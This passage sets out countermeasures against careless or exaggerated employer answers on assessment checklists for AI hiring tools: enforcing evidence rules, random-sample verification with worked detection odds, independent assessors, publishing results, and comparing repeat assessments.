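The first is to enforce the assessment plan's rules on evidence and on reasons for "not applicable". Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, but people can easily meet it with padding, and software can already draft checklist answers for researchers. They also suggest disabling the detailed questions when someone rejects the broad one. That would prevent contradictory answers, but those answers are a useful sign of carelessness.

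The second is to verify a sample. Suppose the employer answers yes to 100 questions and 20 of those answers have no real support. If the assessor picks ten at random and checks them thoroughly, the chance of finding at least one unsupported answer is about 90%. If only five of the 100 are unsupported, the chance falls to 42%. Sampling is good at detecting widespread exaggeration but can easily miss a single serious failure, so the assessor should also check every minimum requirement. The employer should not know which answers are in the sample until it has submitted them all.

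The third countermeasure is to use outside assessors, who have less reason to protect the tool. But they are not automatically independent. Deng and colleagues point out that when a company pays for an evaluation, it often chooses what the evaluators examine and on what terms. The review can then be mostly for show, like token consultation. The contract should set a fee that doesn't depend on the result, let the assessor choose the sample and interview applicants, and prevent the employer from blocking publication. A second assessor should also score about 30 of the questions separately, to show how much the result depends on one person's judgement.

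Fourth, the employer should publish its results, including failed questions, exclusions and the list of tools it considers exempt. Rejected applicants and disability organisations can then challenge answers that an assessor had no reason to doubt. Publication alone is not enough, because many researchers publishing at EMNLP filled in their checklists carelessly even though they apparently knew the checklists would become public.

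A final check is to repeat the assessment and compare the new answers with the old ones line by line. Identical wording after the employer has replaced the model suggests that someone copied last year's form. The "no" answers matter most. If the same ten answers are "no" in both years, the employer hasn't fixed any of the problems it recorded.
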